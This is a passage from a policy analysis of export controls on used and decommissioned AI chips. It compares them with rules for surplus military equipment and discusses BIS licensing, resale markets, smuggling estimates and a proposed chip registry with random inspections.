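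*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes verified decommissioning for dead or obsolete AI chips. Somebody would have to confirm that a chip was out of use before its owner could write it off. This is part of what the paper calls compute security, which means knowing reliably where high-end chips are and keeping them from terrorist groups and small pariah states. The paper draws on the controls on fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

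A government that keeps an inventory of chips needs some check on those removed from it, because a smuggler could otherwise report a working chip as dead and sell it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this check a "wicked problem", an open-ended one in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties. They call adding a location feature to a chip's firmware a "tame" technical problem.

An inspector has to identify the chip before it is destroyed as well as see the remains. Otherwise, a recycler with a dead A100 and a working H100 could shred the A100, report it as the H100, and sell the H100. An inspector who arrived afterwards would find only fragments and a certificate. GAO's undercover buyers exposed a similar weakness in 2006 when they bought a miscoded part.

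### Old weapons and old chips

Some arms leave ITAR because of their age, but they usually remain controlled under the Commerce Department's list. The Munitions List excludes unarmed military aircraft built before 1956, unless someone has modified them since. Adding safety equipment such as a transponder does not count as a modification. An unarmed, unmodified jet trainer from 1951 therefore comes under Commerce's entry for military aircraft, and its owner may still need a licence to export it.

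Before 2013, ITAR released old cargo planes from control by model instead of date. The exempt models included the C-45 through the C-118, as long as they had only piston engines and were not specifically equipped for military operations.

Old guns have similar exemptions. Artillery made between 1890 and 1919 is on the Commerce list, so a field gun from the First World War is outside ITAR. The Pentagon's coding tables still give it code D, so staff would normally have to destroy it before a sale. Smaller firearms made from 1890 to 1898 have the less restrictive code A. Even new reproductions of those firearms have code A, which suggests that the age of the design matters more than the age of the object.

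The choice of year is partly arbitrary. The *Cat VIII Working Draft* (2010), a proposed revision of the Munitions List's aircraft category, listed obsolete military aircraft "manufactured before 19XX" and left the year to be filled in. The aircraft also had to be out of the American inventory. That second condition would have been a poor guide on its own, because the F-14 met it as soon as the Navy retired its last one, while Iran still wanted parts.

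The EAR have no age limit for AI chips. NVIDIA released the A100 in 2020, and its TPP of 4,992 is still above the top-tier threshold of 4,800. Wear does not lower TPP, so the A100 will still be above 4,800 in 2040. The V100, from 2017, is outside entry 3A090 because of its TPP of about 2,000, not its age.

An age rule would work differently for chips than it does for aircraft. The aircraft exemption covers only those made before 1956, so it applies to a shrinking number of antique aircraft. A rule that released each chip model after six years would release the H100 in 2028, even if it were still useful to barred buyers. A rule based on each chip's date of manufacture would release later-made H100s later, but sellers would have to prove when each chip was made.

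### Raising the threshold

Computers have left export control mainly because the US government raised the performance threshold. In the 1990s it measured performance in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). From 1996, exporters to a group of countries that included China, Russia and India needed a licence for computers above 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers.

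In 1999 an ordinary desktop computer, Apple's Power Mac G4, was fast enough to exceed the lower limit. The government raised the limits several times, to 190,000 MTOPS by 2002. In 2006 it replaced MTOPS with the weighted teraflop, and it has since raised the limit measured in that unit too.

If a German bank had bought an American computer of 10,000 MTOPS in 1997, it would have needed an American licence to resell it to a civilian company in China that year. By the end of 2002, the computer's speed would no longer have made a licence necessary, and nobody had to inspect the computer, prove its age or know where it was for that to change.

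This is a better precedent for releasing used AI chips than anything in the rules for surplus arms. The government was responding to the spread of fast computers, which made requiring a licence for any one of them less and less useful. The same reasoning would support releasing an AI chip once barred buyers could easily get something as good elsewhere, but not just because its American owner had bought a better one.

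BIS would also have to change more than one number. Raising the TPP threshold from 4,800 to 5,000 looks like enough to release the A100 from the top tier, but the performance density test would still catch it. Density is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres, and the top tier's limit is 5.92. For the A100:

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

When the State Department shortened its list of controlled items, most of the items it removed went to the Commerce Department's list. The aircraft category had previously covered any part modified for military aircraft, however minor. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2013) replaced this with a list of particular parts and kept a general control only for parts specially designed for certain aircraft with stealth features, such as the B-2 and F-35. Other parts specially designed for military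 aircraft moved to the Commerce list on 15 October 2013, and the two departments timed their rules to avoid a gap. A surplus dealer holding such parts had to follow different regulations from that day, but the parts were still under export control.

### The January 2026 policy

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) changed how it reviews licence applications for advanced AI chips, without releasing any chips from control. Officials had previously started from a presumption that they would deny a licence to send such chips to China. They now decide case by case on exports to China and Macau of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the rate at which the processor can exchange data with its memory) below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 qualifies for this review, but the GB300 does not.

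Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in an announcement that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The case for raising the old computer thresholds was similar, but Chinese companies could not easily get a substitute for the H200. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese companies buy just under a million H200s. That is more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026.

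BIS expected only about 100 more licence applications a year. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster. However, according to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the Chinese government reportedly told several companies in January that it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions.

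The rule does not mention used chips, so its effect on them depends on where they are.

The owner of a used H200 in Virginia can apply under the easier policy, because the sale would be an export from the United States. However, BIS wrote the conditions with manufacturers in mind. The applicant must report how many units of that model have gone to American customers, and show that the exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them. A used chip takes up no factory capacity, but a second-hand dealer would have trouble getting the shipment figures.

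BIS also caps exports of each model to China and Macau at half the total computing power of that model shipped to American customers. Under BIS's text, the count of American shipments starts when the model first went on sale to American customers. Covington describes it as starting when the exporter began shipping the chips. If Covington's version were right and only the exporter's own shipments counted, a reseller who had sold few H200s in the United States could send very few to China.

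Before export, an independent American laboratory must test the shipment, or a sample of it, and confirm that the chips' performance is at or below the figures in the application. The test is meant to catch chips more powerful than the applicant claims, so a worn H200 would probably pass.

If the used H200 is in Malaysia, sending it to China is a re-export, and BIS still presumes it will deny a licence. The owner could ship the chip to the United States for testing and apply to export it from there. But the government introduced a 25 per cent tariff on such chips at the same time, and Covington expects the tariff to apply to chips imported for testing.

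The presumption of denial still applies when a chip already in China is resold there. Tang and Tran report that the new licences also restrict resale, but doubt that American officials can audit this once the chips are in China.

The policy therefore helps a manufacturer sell new H200s to China much more than it helps anyone abroad sell old ones. A rule that released chips from control because of their age would help sellers of old chips more than manufacturers of new ones.

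### What counts as a dead chip

BIS could release dead chips from control, but it would have to define "dead". It could require that the chip does not work, that nobody can repair it, that its performance has fallen below the threshold, or that somebody has physically destroyed it. Data-centre owners are likely to face cases where the choice of definition matters.

| Condition of the chip | Inoperable? | Beyond repair? | Below the threshold? | Destroyed? |
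|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working processor on a failed board | Yes | No | No | No |
| Processor without its memory | Yes | Depends on the workshop | No | No |
| H100 permanently limited to under 2,400 TPP | No | Yes, if "repair" means restoring full speed | Yes | No |
| Working chip that costs too much to run | No | No | No | No |
| Shredded processor | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a data centre removes an H100 module that no longer starts because a power component on its circuit board has failed. The processor is undamaged. Under the present rules it remains controlled, because entry 3A090 describes the integrated circuit and not the board around it. The Pentagon's scrap policy would lead to the same result, since the processor is salvageable. Workshops in China already repair AI chips. If BIS released every inoperable chip, the owner could sell this module to anyone, and the buyer could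 move the processor to a good board.

Removing an H100's memory leaves the processor unable to train a model but does not change its TPP, because the formula leaves memory out. Doing this without damage takes skill, since the memory is in the same package as the processor. The high-bandwidth memory used with AI chips has its own paragraph in the Commerce list, 3A090.c, so someone who separates the two may end up with two controlled items. Morrison Foerster notes that section 744.24, the new rule on data centres, covers the processor but not the memory.

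A processor whose memory has been removed is beyond repair for most data-centre companies. A specialist packaging company might be able to attach new memory, if it could get the memory and if the processor had survived the removal of the old memory.

**A permanent limit.** An owner might disable most of an H100 instead of destroying it. Getting it below 2,400 TPP, and so out of both tiers of the entry, would mean giving up about 85 per cent of its performance:

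1 − (2,400 ÷ 15,832) ≈ 0.85

NVIDIA already did something similar with a new chip, the H20. With a used chip, BIS would have to know whether anyone could undo the change. A software setting that a technician can quickly reverse should not count as permanent. Burning out fuses inside the silicon might, if nobody could restore the disabled circuits. An owner could ask BIS to classify the altered chip, but BIS has no public standard for what makes such a limit permanent.

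**Unprofitable chips.** A working chip can cost its owner more in electricity and space than it earns. Hendrycks and colleagues' word "obsolete" could include such a chip, but a company with cheaper power, or one that cannot lawfully buy anything better, may still want it badly. Tang and Tran write that American data centres are already decommissioning H200s. By the estimate they use, an H200 is about six times as powerful as the H20, which had been the best chip Chinese companies could legally get.

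The right definition of a dead chip depends on what the control is for. The Bureau of Industry and Security said its November 2026 rule was meant to stop companies in arms-embargoed countries from using advanced American chips to train advanced models. Given that aim, a chip is dead when no such company could restore its performance to above the threshold at a price it would be willing to pay.

A test of whether the chip works today would therefore release too many chips from control. Asking whether anyone can repair it comes closest to the purpose of the controls, but an inspector would find that test hard to apply. A repair that isn't worth doing in Virginia, where new chips are on sale and a technician's time is expensive, may be worth doing in Shenzhen. Workshops also get better at repairs, so a chip that is beyond repair in 2026 might be repairable in 2029.

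Physical destruction is much easier to check, but it wastes chips that could do lawful work and boards that could supply spare parts to lawful owners. BIS could reduce the waste by requiring owners to destroy only the processor and letting them sell the power components, cooling parts and anything else that is not itself controlled. The Pentagon does much the same with rifles, destroying the bolt and selling the sling swivels.

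It would probably be best to define a dead chip as one that nobody can practically restore, and to accept destruction of the processor as proof. An owner who wanted to prove it another way, such as by permanently limiting the chip, could ask BIS for a ruling. A broken chip would then stay under control until its owner proved it was dead. If the chip had no resale value, this would cost the owner little beyond the inspection.

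Ending control is harder for working chips, because destroying one also destroys its lawful resale value. Unless BIS raises its thresholds, an old but working A100 remains controlled whether its owner keeps it or sells it to a permitted buyer.

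## How the market in used AI chips differs from the market in surplus arms

The third premise of the argument from surplus arms is that used AI chips are like surplus arms in the respects that matter. Wrongful Pentagon sales fell after staff began inspecting mixed lots by hand, and the surplus route for F-14 parts closed after the Pentagon stopped selling them and destroyed the sensitive ones. Both measures relied on an owner who could examine each item and decide not to sell it, which suggests that the comparison depends on whether used chips have such an owner.

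### Who sells used chips

Many sellers are companies that bought chips to rent out computing power. Philpot's *Used GPUs for AI* describes large cloud companies selling old hardware to recover capital and smaller ones buying it. Brokers and online marketplaces connect buyers and sellers, and disposal firms take whole fleets. One such firm, EXIT Technologies, has a sales page, *What Your H100, HGX, and DGX Fleet Is Worth*, that uses the hypothetical example of a finance team with 64 H100s and a four-month-old price quote.

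Some sellers may be lenders that never wanted to own chips. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with a fleet of H100s as security, according to *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) by Barkr, which values such collateral for lenders. If a borrower like this defaults, the lender has thousands of chips to sell and good reason to sell them quickly. A leasing company can be in the same position when a customer returns its servers.

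Barkr also reports that Blackwell chips, the NVIDIA generation that includes the B200 and B300, reached the resale market in early 2026, mainly from cancelled orders and reassigned short leases. A chip from a cancelled order may never have been switched on, so the resale market includes new chips as well as old ones. This makes the evidence on smuggling harder to interpret.

### How long chips stay in service

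The research group Epoch AI measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last leading model trained on it. For the V100 and later designs, the median was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years.

AI chips can keep earning money for years. Microsoft's cloud business retired its V100 machines in September 2025, after about seven and a half years by Barkr's count. Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server and that its A100s were sold out, according to Fintool's *AWS CEO Matt Garman* (2026).

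The hardware can last too. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke looks at Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019. In its best-cooled section, more than 95 per cent of the GPUs survived for three years, and from just over 60 per cent to above 90 per cent survived for six, depending on how close they were to the cold air. Goedecke concedes that newer chips draw more power and may wear out faster.

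Investors disagree about how many years a company should take to write off the cost of a chip. The National Law Review reports that the investor Michael Burry thinks two to three years is realistic, while NVIDIA says its customers use four to six. Amazon cut the period for some of its servers from six years to five in January 2025, according to Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes*. The write-off period matters for export control mainly because it can affect when an owner sells, and a chip that has been written down to nothing may still work for years.

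### What used chips fetch, and who buys them

In December 2025 the resale market looked weak. The price of renting an H100 had fallen from a peak of more than $8 an hour to about $2.10. *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025), published on the blog of Princeton University's technology-policy centre (CITP), predicted that H100s would soon be uneconomical to run wherever electricity was short. An owner with a fixed power supply could earn more by replacing them with newer chips.

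The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Some customers were renewing at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier, and some contracts now run to 2028. A few renters were subletting parts of their clusters.

In April 2026 Barkr put the resale price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000 and that of an A100 at $10,000 to $15,000. Its index of used-GPU prices, which adjusts for the mix of models, was at its highest since it began in July 2024. Barkr and SemiAnalysis both sell data or valuations to people in this market. Other sellers quote lower prices. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished A100s with the smaller of two memory sizes at about $7,800, and warned that published figures are mostly asking prices.

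An H100 rented out all year at the March price brings in:

$2.35 × 24 × 365 ≈ $20,600

That is revenue before electricity and other costs, but it explains why owners were keeping old chips. In about a year and a half, they could take in as much revenue as the resale price and still own the chip.

Lawful buyers of A100s include universities, regional cloud companies and businesses that run smaller models. Buyers can do little with a used server unless they have enough power, cooling and networking, and people who know how to run it. Barkr values a server in a working data centre more highly than the same server in a warehouse. It also finds that eight-chip servers sell about four times as fast as single cards, which need a compatible machine to plug into.

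While the shortage lasts, relatively few old chips will leave their original data centres. Much of the problem of used chips will therefore come later, when owners start to replace the 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s that IFP counted at the end of 2025.

### How many chips reach China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's total AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's.

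Epoch made the estimate in two ways. The first started with public allegations from indictments and press investigations, which covered about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. This measure counts an A100 as about a third of an H100 and a B200 as more than two. Epoch discounted the allegations for errors and for chips that may never have arrived, then scaled the total up to account for undetected smuggling. Its median assumption, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that about a quarter of the smuggling had been detected. The result was about 530,000.

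Epoch also used sales within China to estimate how many chips were smuggled. It multiplied the number of vendors by the chips each might sell in a year, then added an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling. For 2024, it assumed 38 to 150 vendors, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips, and arrived at a total of about 700,000. The published estimate combines this figure with the one based on smuggling allegations, giving more weight to the allegations because some include exact quantities.

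The two methods give fairly similar estimates, but each rests on a guess that could be wrong by a factor of several. If investigators had found most of the smuggling, the true total would be near the bottom of the range. Epoch's figure leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Even the bottom of the range suggests that legal status alone does little to stop shipments. American rules barred the shipment of these chips to China without a licence, and the chips arrived anyway. As with surplus arms, nobody knows how many more would have gone without the rules.

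### New chips through resellers, old chips from data centres

Most of the smuggling on record involves new chips. Two cases make up about 89 per cent of the computing power on Epoch's list. In one, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted new machines. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported about 50,000 more chips from NVIDIA and its suppliers than NVIDIA later counted at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

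The list includes only 466 chips that Epoch identifies as A100s, the oldest model on it, and those could have been new when they were smuggled. Epoch does not try to separate used chips from new ones.

The case of Hao Global, a company near Houston, is smaller but better documented. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. They falsified the shipping papers, and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the chips. Hsu and the company pleaded guilty in October 2025.

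Hao Global bought chips from a supplier in North Carolina and routed them through Singapore and Malaysia, according to Covering Katy, a local news site. About $50 million worth reached China. Epoch, citing the plea deal, counts 1,776 chips, or roughly $28,000 each. That price fits a new or used H100, though buying in bulk from a supplier suggests the chips were new.

The most direct report of used chips going to China is Li's 2025 article *China reportedly turning to second-hand Nvidia A100, H100 GPUs after H20 ban*. It cites unnamed industry sources who described large volumes of retired systems arriving from overseas. Such sources are weak evidence of volume, and no court case yet confirms the claim.

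Prices show that Chinese buyers want old chips. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that by June 2026 five-year-old A100 servers were selling in China for up to 600,000 yuan ($82,000), about three times the price in late 2025. But some of those servers may have been in China all along. The United States did not restrict exports of the A100 to China until October 2022, so a Chinese company could have bought one lawfully in 2021 and resold it within China in 2026.

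If a server at that price holds the usual eight chips, each A100 costs about $10,000, roughly the bottom of Barkr's range for used A100s elsewhere, so a smuggler would make little profit on it. The profit is in newer hardware. Chinese traders have quoted steeply rising prices for a server with eight B300s. *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at $1 million in China* (Pan, Mo and Chen, 2026) reports the earliest of these quotes. The Financial Times later reported higher ones, and OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market* summarises its report. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports the highest price so far.

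| Date | Price of a B300 server in China | US price given for comparison | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan (about $590,000) | About $500,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan (about $1 million) | About $550,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | More than 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | About $400,000 | OODA Loop |
| November 2026 | Up to $3.4 million | A fifth to a sixth of the Chinese price | Ferreira |

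The servers may have had different configurations, and asking prices in Shenzhen may differ from sale prices. Still, the premium over the American price has risen from under 20 per cent in late 2025 to several hundred per cent now. Pan's sources attributed the spring increase to strong demand and to the arrests in the Supermicro case, which frightened suppliers. Enforcement that makes chips scarcer in China also makes smuggling them more profitable.

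In the same month, thousands of B300s came up for sale outside the usual channels after BIS restricted Chinese companies' remote access to chips, according to a CNBC report relayed by Stan (2026) in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale*. Jack Duhamel, president of the marketplace GPU Mart, said the rule directly caused the sales. Two other people said the chips had been meant for data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

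These are resales of fairly new chips. NVIDIA began shipping the B300 in September 2025, so none had been in service for much more than a year, and some may never have been installed. An offer for sale also does not show that a barred buyer got the chips, since an American cloud company might want them just as much.

A rule aimed only at worn-out chips would miss most of the known problem. The comparison with surplus arms is more useful if "used" means any chip that has left its first owner, just as a radio sold by the Pentagon counts as surplus whether or not anyone ever switched it on.

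### What the two markets have in common

Both markets attract barred buyers, including some of the same ones. Iran sought F-14 parts for decades, and a Shenzhen vendor told a reporter that Iranians and Russians buy NVIDIA chips from him, according to Stan. *A Chinese reseller is pitching Nvidia B300 servers stored in Malaysia* (Amir, 2026) describes an offer of such servers to buyers in Russia.

Chips and weapon parts are also worth a lot for their size. A used H100 costs as much as a small car, and Epoch's list of smuggling cases includes a college student with six A100s. The time selector unit that GAO's investigators bought originally cost the Pentagon about as much as a dozen used H100s.

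AI chips and surplus arms both last long enough to pass through several owners. A chip's working life is short compared with that of an F-14 part, which may be useful to Iran for as long as the aircraft flies, and a chip loses value as newer ones come out. But buyers still compete for the A100 after six years on the market, so checking only the first sale could leave years in which nobody tracks where a chip goes.

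All this supports having some control on resale. It says much less about whether the Pentagon's methods would work for chips.

### A single public seller and many private ones

Because the Pentagon owns its surplus, it can inspect, withhold or destroy an item without persuading anyone else. This allowed it to stop selling F-14 parts quickly. H100s belong to cloud companies, lenders, universities and brokers in many countries, so no official can take them off the market in that way.

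A refusal is also more effective when there is a single seller. If the DLA rejects a bidder, they cannot try another branch of the Pentagon, though a private surplus dealer might still sell to them. A broker looking for used chips can go from one cloud company to another, and the second will probably not know that the first refused.

Destroying used AI chips would also cost their owners a larger share of the purchase price than destroying surplus arms cost the Pentagon. Usable surplus sold for a tiny fraction of its original cost, so the Pentagon lost little by shredding it. Barkr finds that an AI chip loses 30 to 40 per cent of its list price in the first year and then holds its value for two to four years. A cloud company that shredded three-year-old H100s would lose more than half of what it paid for them.

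The government does not hear about many sales of used AI chips. Neither party to a sale inside the United States has to tell BIS, and BIS can refuse a resale in Malaysia only if the seller applies for a licence.

The most serious weakness in the analogy is that chips have no equivalent of the Pentagon to inspect them before they are sold. Inspection before sale seemed to be what worked for military surplus. The government could order private sellers to check their buyers, but it would then be relying on companies that lose money whenever they turn a customer down, much as it relies on the Phoenix dealer who resells surplus radios.

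The number of sellers would matter less if a few large deals accounted for most of the chips. Two entries dominate Epoch's list, which suggests that this might be the case, although the list may overstate the share of large deals because they are probably easier to detect. A rule that covered only large sales would miss most sellers but might still cover most of the computing power.

### Weapon parts and general-purpose processors

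By 2007 Iran was the only country still flying the F-14, so any foreign order for F-14 parts was suspicious. An order for 64 H100s from Kuala Lumpur is not suspicious in itself, because a bank, a university or a start-up could want the same chips as a weapons laboratory.

Smugglers take advantage of AI chips' resemblance to ordinary electronics. Prosecutors allege that Fanyue Gong, whom they charged alongside the Hao Global case, had workers in American warehouses replace the NVIDIA labels on GPUs with labels for an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". The shipping papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts. A customs officer who opened such a box would see the kind of electronics that people lawfully ship across borders every day.

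Buyers inside China can also hide chips in ordinary purchases. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the Washington research organisation C4ADS, examined procurement contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained at least 56 restricted chips worth $1.7 million, often within large orders for many products. Regional resellers with no established licence to sell NVIDIA products handled many of the deals. One state institute bought four A100s for a communications platform, and a maritime university sought chips to control a container terminal remotely.

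Some of the buyers may have stated their purposes truthfully. C4ADS worries about the institutions' ties to the military, which inspectors could not detect by examining the chips.

The analogy is weaker here, at least for weapon parts. A DEMIL code lets Pentagon staff decide from the item alone that an F-14 antenna should be shredded. An H100 would get the same code whether the buyer was a hospital or a missile designer, so the control has to depend on the buyer. GAO's investigators used false identities to defeat the surplus system's checks on buyers.

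Surplus items on the Commerce list are a closer match for used AI chips. Like the chips, the radios in Arizona have lawful civilian uses, and the Pentagon releases them intact to buyers it has assessed. But the Pentagon judged the radios non-sensitive before releasing them, whereas BIS controls H100s because it considers them sensitive.

### How many items it takes to do harm

One antenna can return a grounded F-14 to service, but training an advanced AI model in a useful time takes many H100s. BIS's November rule treats the computing power a data centre supplies to Chinese companies as significant only from 758 H100s upwards. The 56 chips that C4ADS found would fill seven servers, well below that threshold.

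Even a 1 per cent leak from the 3.56 million chips in IFP's count would be 35,600 chips, about 47 times the number at BIS's threshold. They could train large models if they were in one data centre, but would mostly run existing models or train small ones if they were split among a thousand buyers with about 36 each. An auditor who measured only the leakage rate could not tell which had happened.

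Chinese middlemen combine small lots of chips into larger ones. Epoch recounts press interviews from 2024 in which one vendor said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time and another described an order for 2,000. A smuggler who brings in eight chips may be supplying a much larger cluster without knowing it.

Quantity therefore changes what a control should target. The Pentagon has to worry about every surplus item coded for destruction. A government concerned about the training of advanced models could let many small chip sales pass and concentrate on large orders and on buyers who accumulate chips from several sellers. It would have to accept that barred buyers would get enough chips to run models that others had trained, and a few servers may be enough for some military or surveillance work.

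The final user of a large number of chips is also harder to hide than the final user of a weapon part. A running cluster at BIS's threshold may draw nearly a megawatt, and its servers need fast networking to train a model together, whereas a collector can hide a gunsight in a drawer. This makes chips more practical to control than surplus arms in one respect, although idle servers in a broker's warehouse are easier to hide because they need hardly any power.

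### Spare parts and repair

Iran could make few F-14 parts itself, and a missing part could ground an aircraft, so cutting off the supply of parts might ground part of a fleet within months. A large cluster of AI chips depends less on replacements. If 5 per cent of its GPUs fail in three years, as on the well-cooled part of Titan, the operator can keep using the rest, so cutting off spare chips would weaken the cluster slowly.

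NVIDIA has some power over diverted systems because it refuses to service or support them. It told Pan and colleagues that this refusal and the growing complexity of its systems made diversion "a recipe for failure". The rising price of B300 servers in China suggests buyers are willing to take the risk. The refusal probably matters more for the newest liquid-cooled racks than for an eight-chip server, which an ordinary data-centre team can maintain.

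Independent workshops do some of the repair work instead. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes repair shops in China that salvage valuable silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs and modify it by hand. A failed module from a lawful data centre in Germany could therefore be worth something in Shenzhen, even though its owner considers it worthless.

Nobody has measured the trade in failed AI modules, and it may be small. It poses a problem similar to the Pentagon's with scrap, where a crushed cabinet can contain a working board, and the remedy could be similar. Export controls should cover the failed modules that operators discard or send away for repair, as well as the working servers they sell. Surplus arms are a stronger precedent here than the difference in spare parts between the two markets would suggest, because Pentagon staff have long had rules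 about what a scrap buyer might recover.

### Using a chip without possessing it

A company can use a chip remotely without ever possessing it, and Chinese companies have reason to do so. According to Pan and colleagues, many Chinese technology companies avoid putting NVIDIA hardware on their books for fear of American sanctions. Some of those priced out of buying a B300 server in April 2026 were looking at rentals, which cost up to 190,000 yuan a month. At a purchase price of 7 million yuan:

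7,000,000 ÷ 190,000 ≈ 37 months

The price of a smuggled server would thus cover about three years' rent. The tenant would also have no smuggled hardware to hide and would not need to find a workshop for repairs.

A surplus item could help Iran only if it left its approved buyer, but a Chinese company can get the computing power it wants from chips that were honestly sold to a Malaysian data centre and never leave it. The analogy with surplus arms focuses on resale, which is the wrong act here, because a data-centre operator can change its customers without selling any chips.

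NVIDIA began to act on this before BIS did. Downing (2026) reported in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* on 9 November that the company's cloud partners faced a 51 per cent non-Chinese quota. By then, a B300 rack cost $2.8 million on the black market.

Restrictions on renting out chips also affect resale, a link that has no parallel in surplus arms. A data centre that loses its Chinese tenants can look for others, and Stan reports that some data centres in Asia have been offering spare capacity to American customers. The data centre could also sell its chips, and in November sellers in Shenzhen were asking five or six times the American price for a B300 server.

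## Keeping track of chips after they change hands

An H100 in Kuala Lumpur is still subject to the EAR after its third sale, but BIS may not know it is there. Tao Burga of IFP writes in AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the initial export.

BIS has some records, because licence applications and export filings give quantities and end users. But Avellar and Grunewald point out that these records count all the chips a company has received, without subtracting those it no longer has. If a Malaysian company imports 2,000 chips and sells 1,500 of them, the export records still show 2,000. The EAR's general record-keeping rules don't require inventory logs, but data centres that BIS has approved as Data Center Validated End Users must keep them and report to BIS twice a year.

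Some proposals for tracking chips would have owners report what they hold, while others would have officials or auditors check the chips. Several of these methods work well for the first buyer but badly for the third, because they rely on a contract, licence or address that a resale makes obsolete.

### The chip registry

In CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Fist and Grunewald proposed that BIS keep a central registry of exported AI chips and their owners. An owner would have to report when a chip was "resold, destroyed, or lost". BIS could make this reporting a condition of export licences, which it would normally grant, much as it already requires reports on certain high-performance computers after shipment. Every two weeks, officials would pick chips at random and tell their owners to submit them for inspection. If an owner couldn't produce a chip, BIS could investigate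 that owner and any previous ones.

Later versions add the chip's location. Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering chips at specific sites, and want the registry to cover re-exports from third countries as well as exports from the United States. They doubt that every foreign government would cooperate. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, "even if the chip changes hands multiple times". That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party.

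In a registry that recorded locations, the life of one H100 might look like this:

| Event | Who reports it | New entry |
|---|---|---|
| First sale, 2027 | The exporter and the buyer, a Malaysian cloud company | Serial number, owner, data centre in Kuala Lumpur |
| Resale, 2029 | The cloud company and the buyer, a Thai university | New owner, new address, number of any BIS licence |
| Relocation, 2031 | The university | New building |
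| Destruction, 2033 | The university and its recycler | Date and proof of destruction; BIS closes the entry |

The first entry is the easiest to get. A few large companies make most of the first sales, and they already file export papers.

The resale is harder to track, because BIS might never hear of it from anyone else. But the cloud company has a reason to report it, because if it doesn't, it remains the owner on record and the next inspection request will be for a chip it no longer has. People who sell a car notify the authorities for much the same reason, to avoid getting the buyer's parking fines. This incentive is weak for a company that expects to close down soon after the sale.

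The relocation involves no sale, and it needs no licence if the university stays in Thailand and keeps using the chips for the same purpose. Owners are more likely to forget to report a relocation than any other event. If the university did forget, an inspector would find an empty room and might suspect smuggling. The last entry depends on what counts as a dead chip.

Each resale is another chance for the record to go wrong. Suppose owners report 95 per cent of resales, and that a chip with one missing entry never gets back into the registry. After three resales, the registry would have the right owner for about 86 per cent of chips:

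0.95³ ≈ 0.86

If owners reported only 80 per cent of resales, the figure would be 51 per cent. BIS would still have the name of the last owner who reported, which is more than the Pentagon has for a surplus radio after its second sale.

A registry of exported chips would also miss chips smuggled out of the United States. Hao Global bought its chips from a supplier in North Carolina and sent them abroad under false papers, so the registry would never have listed them. To catch such a case, BIS would need to register chips at their first sale, even to an American buyer. It could not require this through export licences, because a domestic sale doesn't need one. ITAR doesn't require domestic sales of gunsights to be registered either, so neither the surplus system nor the 2023 proposal is a precedent for such a registry.

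### How many chips to inspect

Fist and Grunewald do not assume that owners tell the truth. Their random inspections are meant to show whether chips are being smuggled on a large scale, which takes far fewer checks than finding every missing chip.

Suppose the registry lists S chips and smugglers have taken N of them. The chance that a randomly chosen chip is still with its owner is 1 − N/S, and the chance that n chosen chips are all still with their owners is about (1 − N/S) raised to the power n. If BIS wants to find at least one missing chip with probability p, it needs this many inspections:

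n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − N/S)

If 10,000 of the million chips on the list were missing, BIS would need to inspect 229 chips at random to have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. Repeating this every six months would mean inspecting about 460 chips a year, or roughly one in every 2,000.

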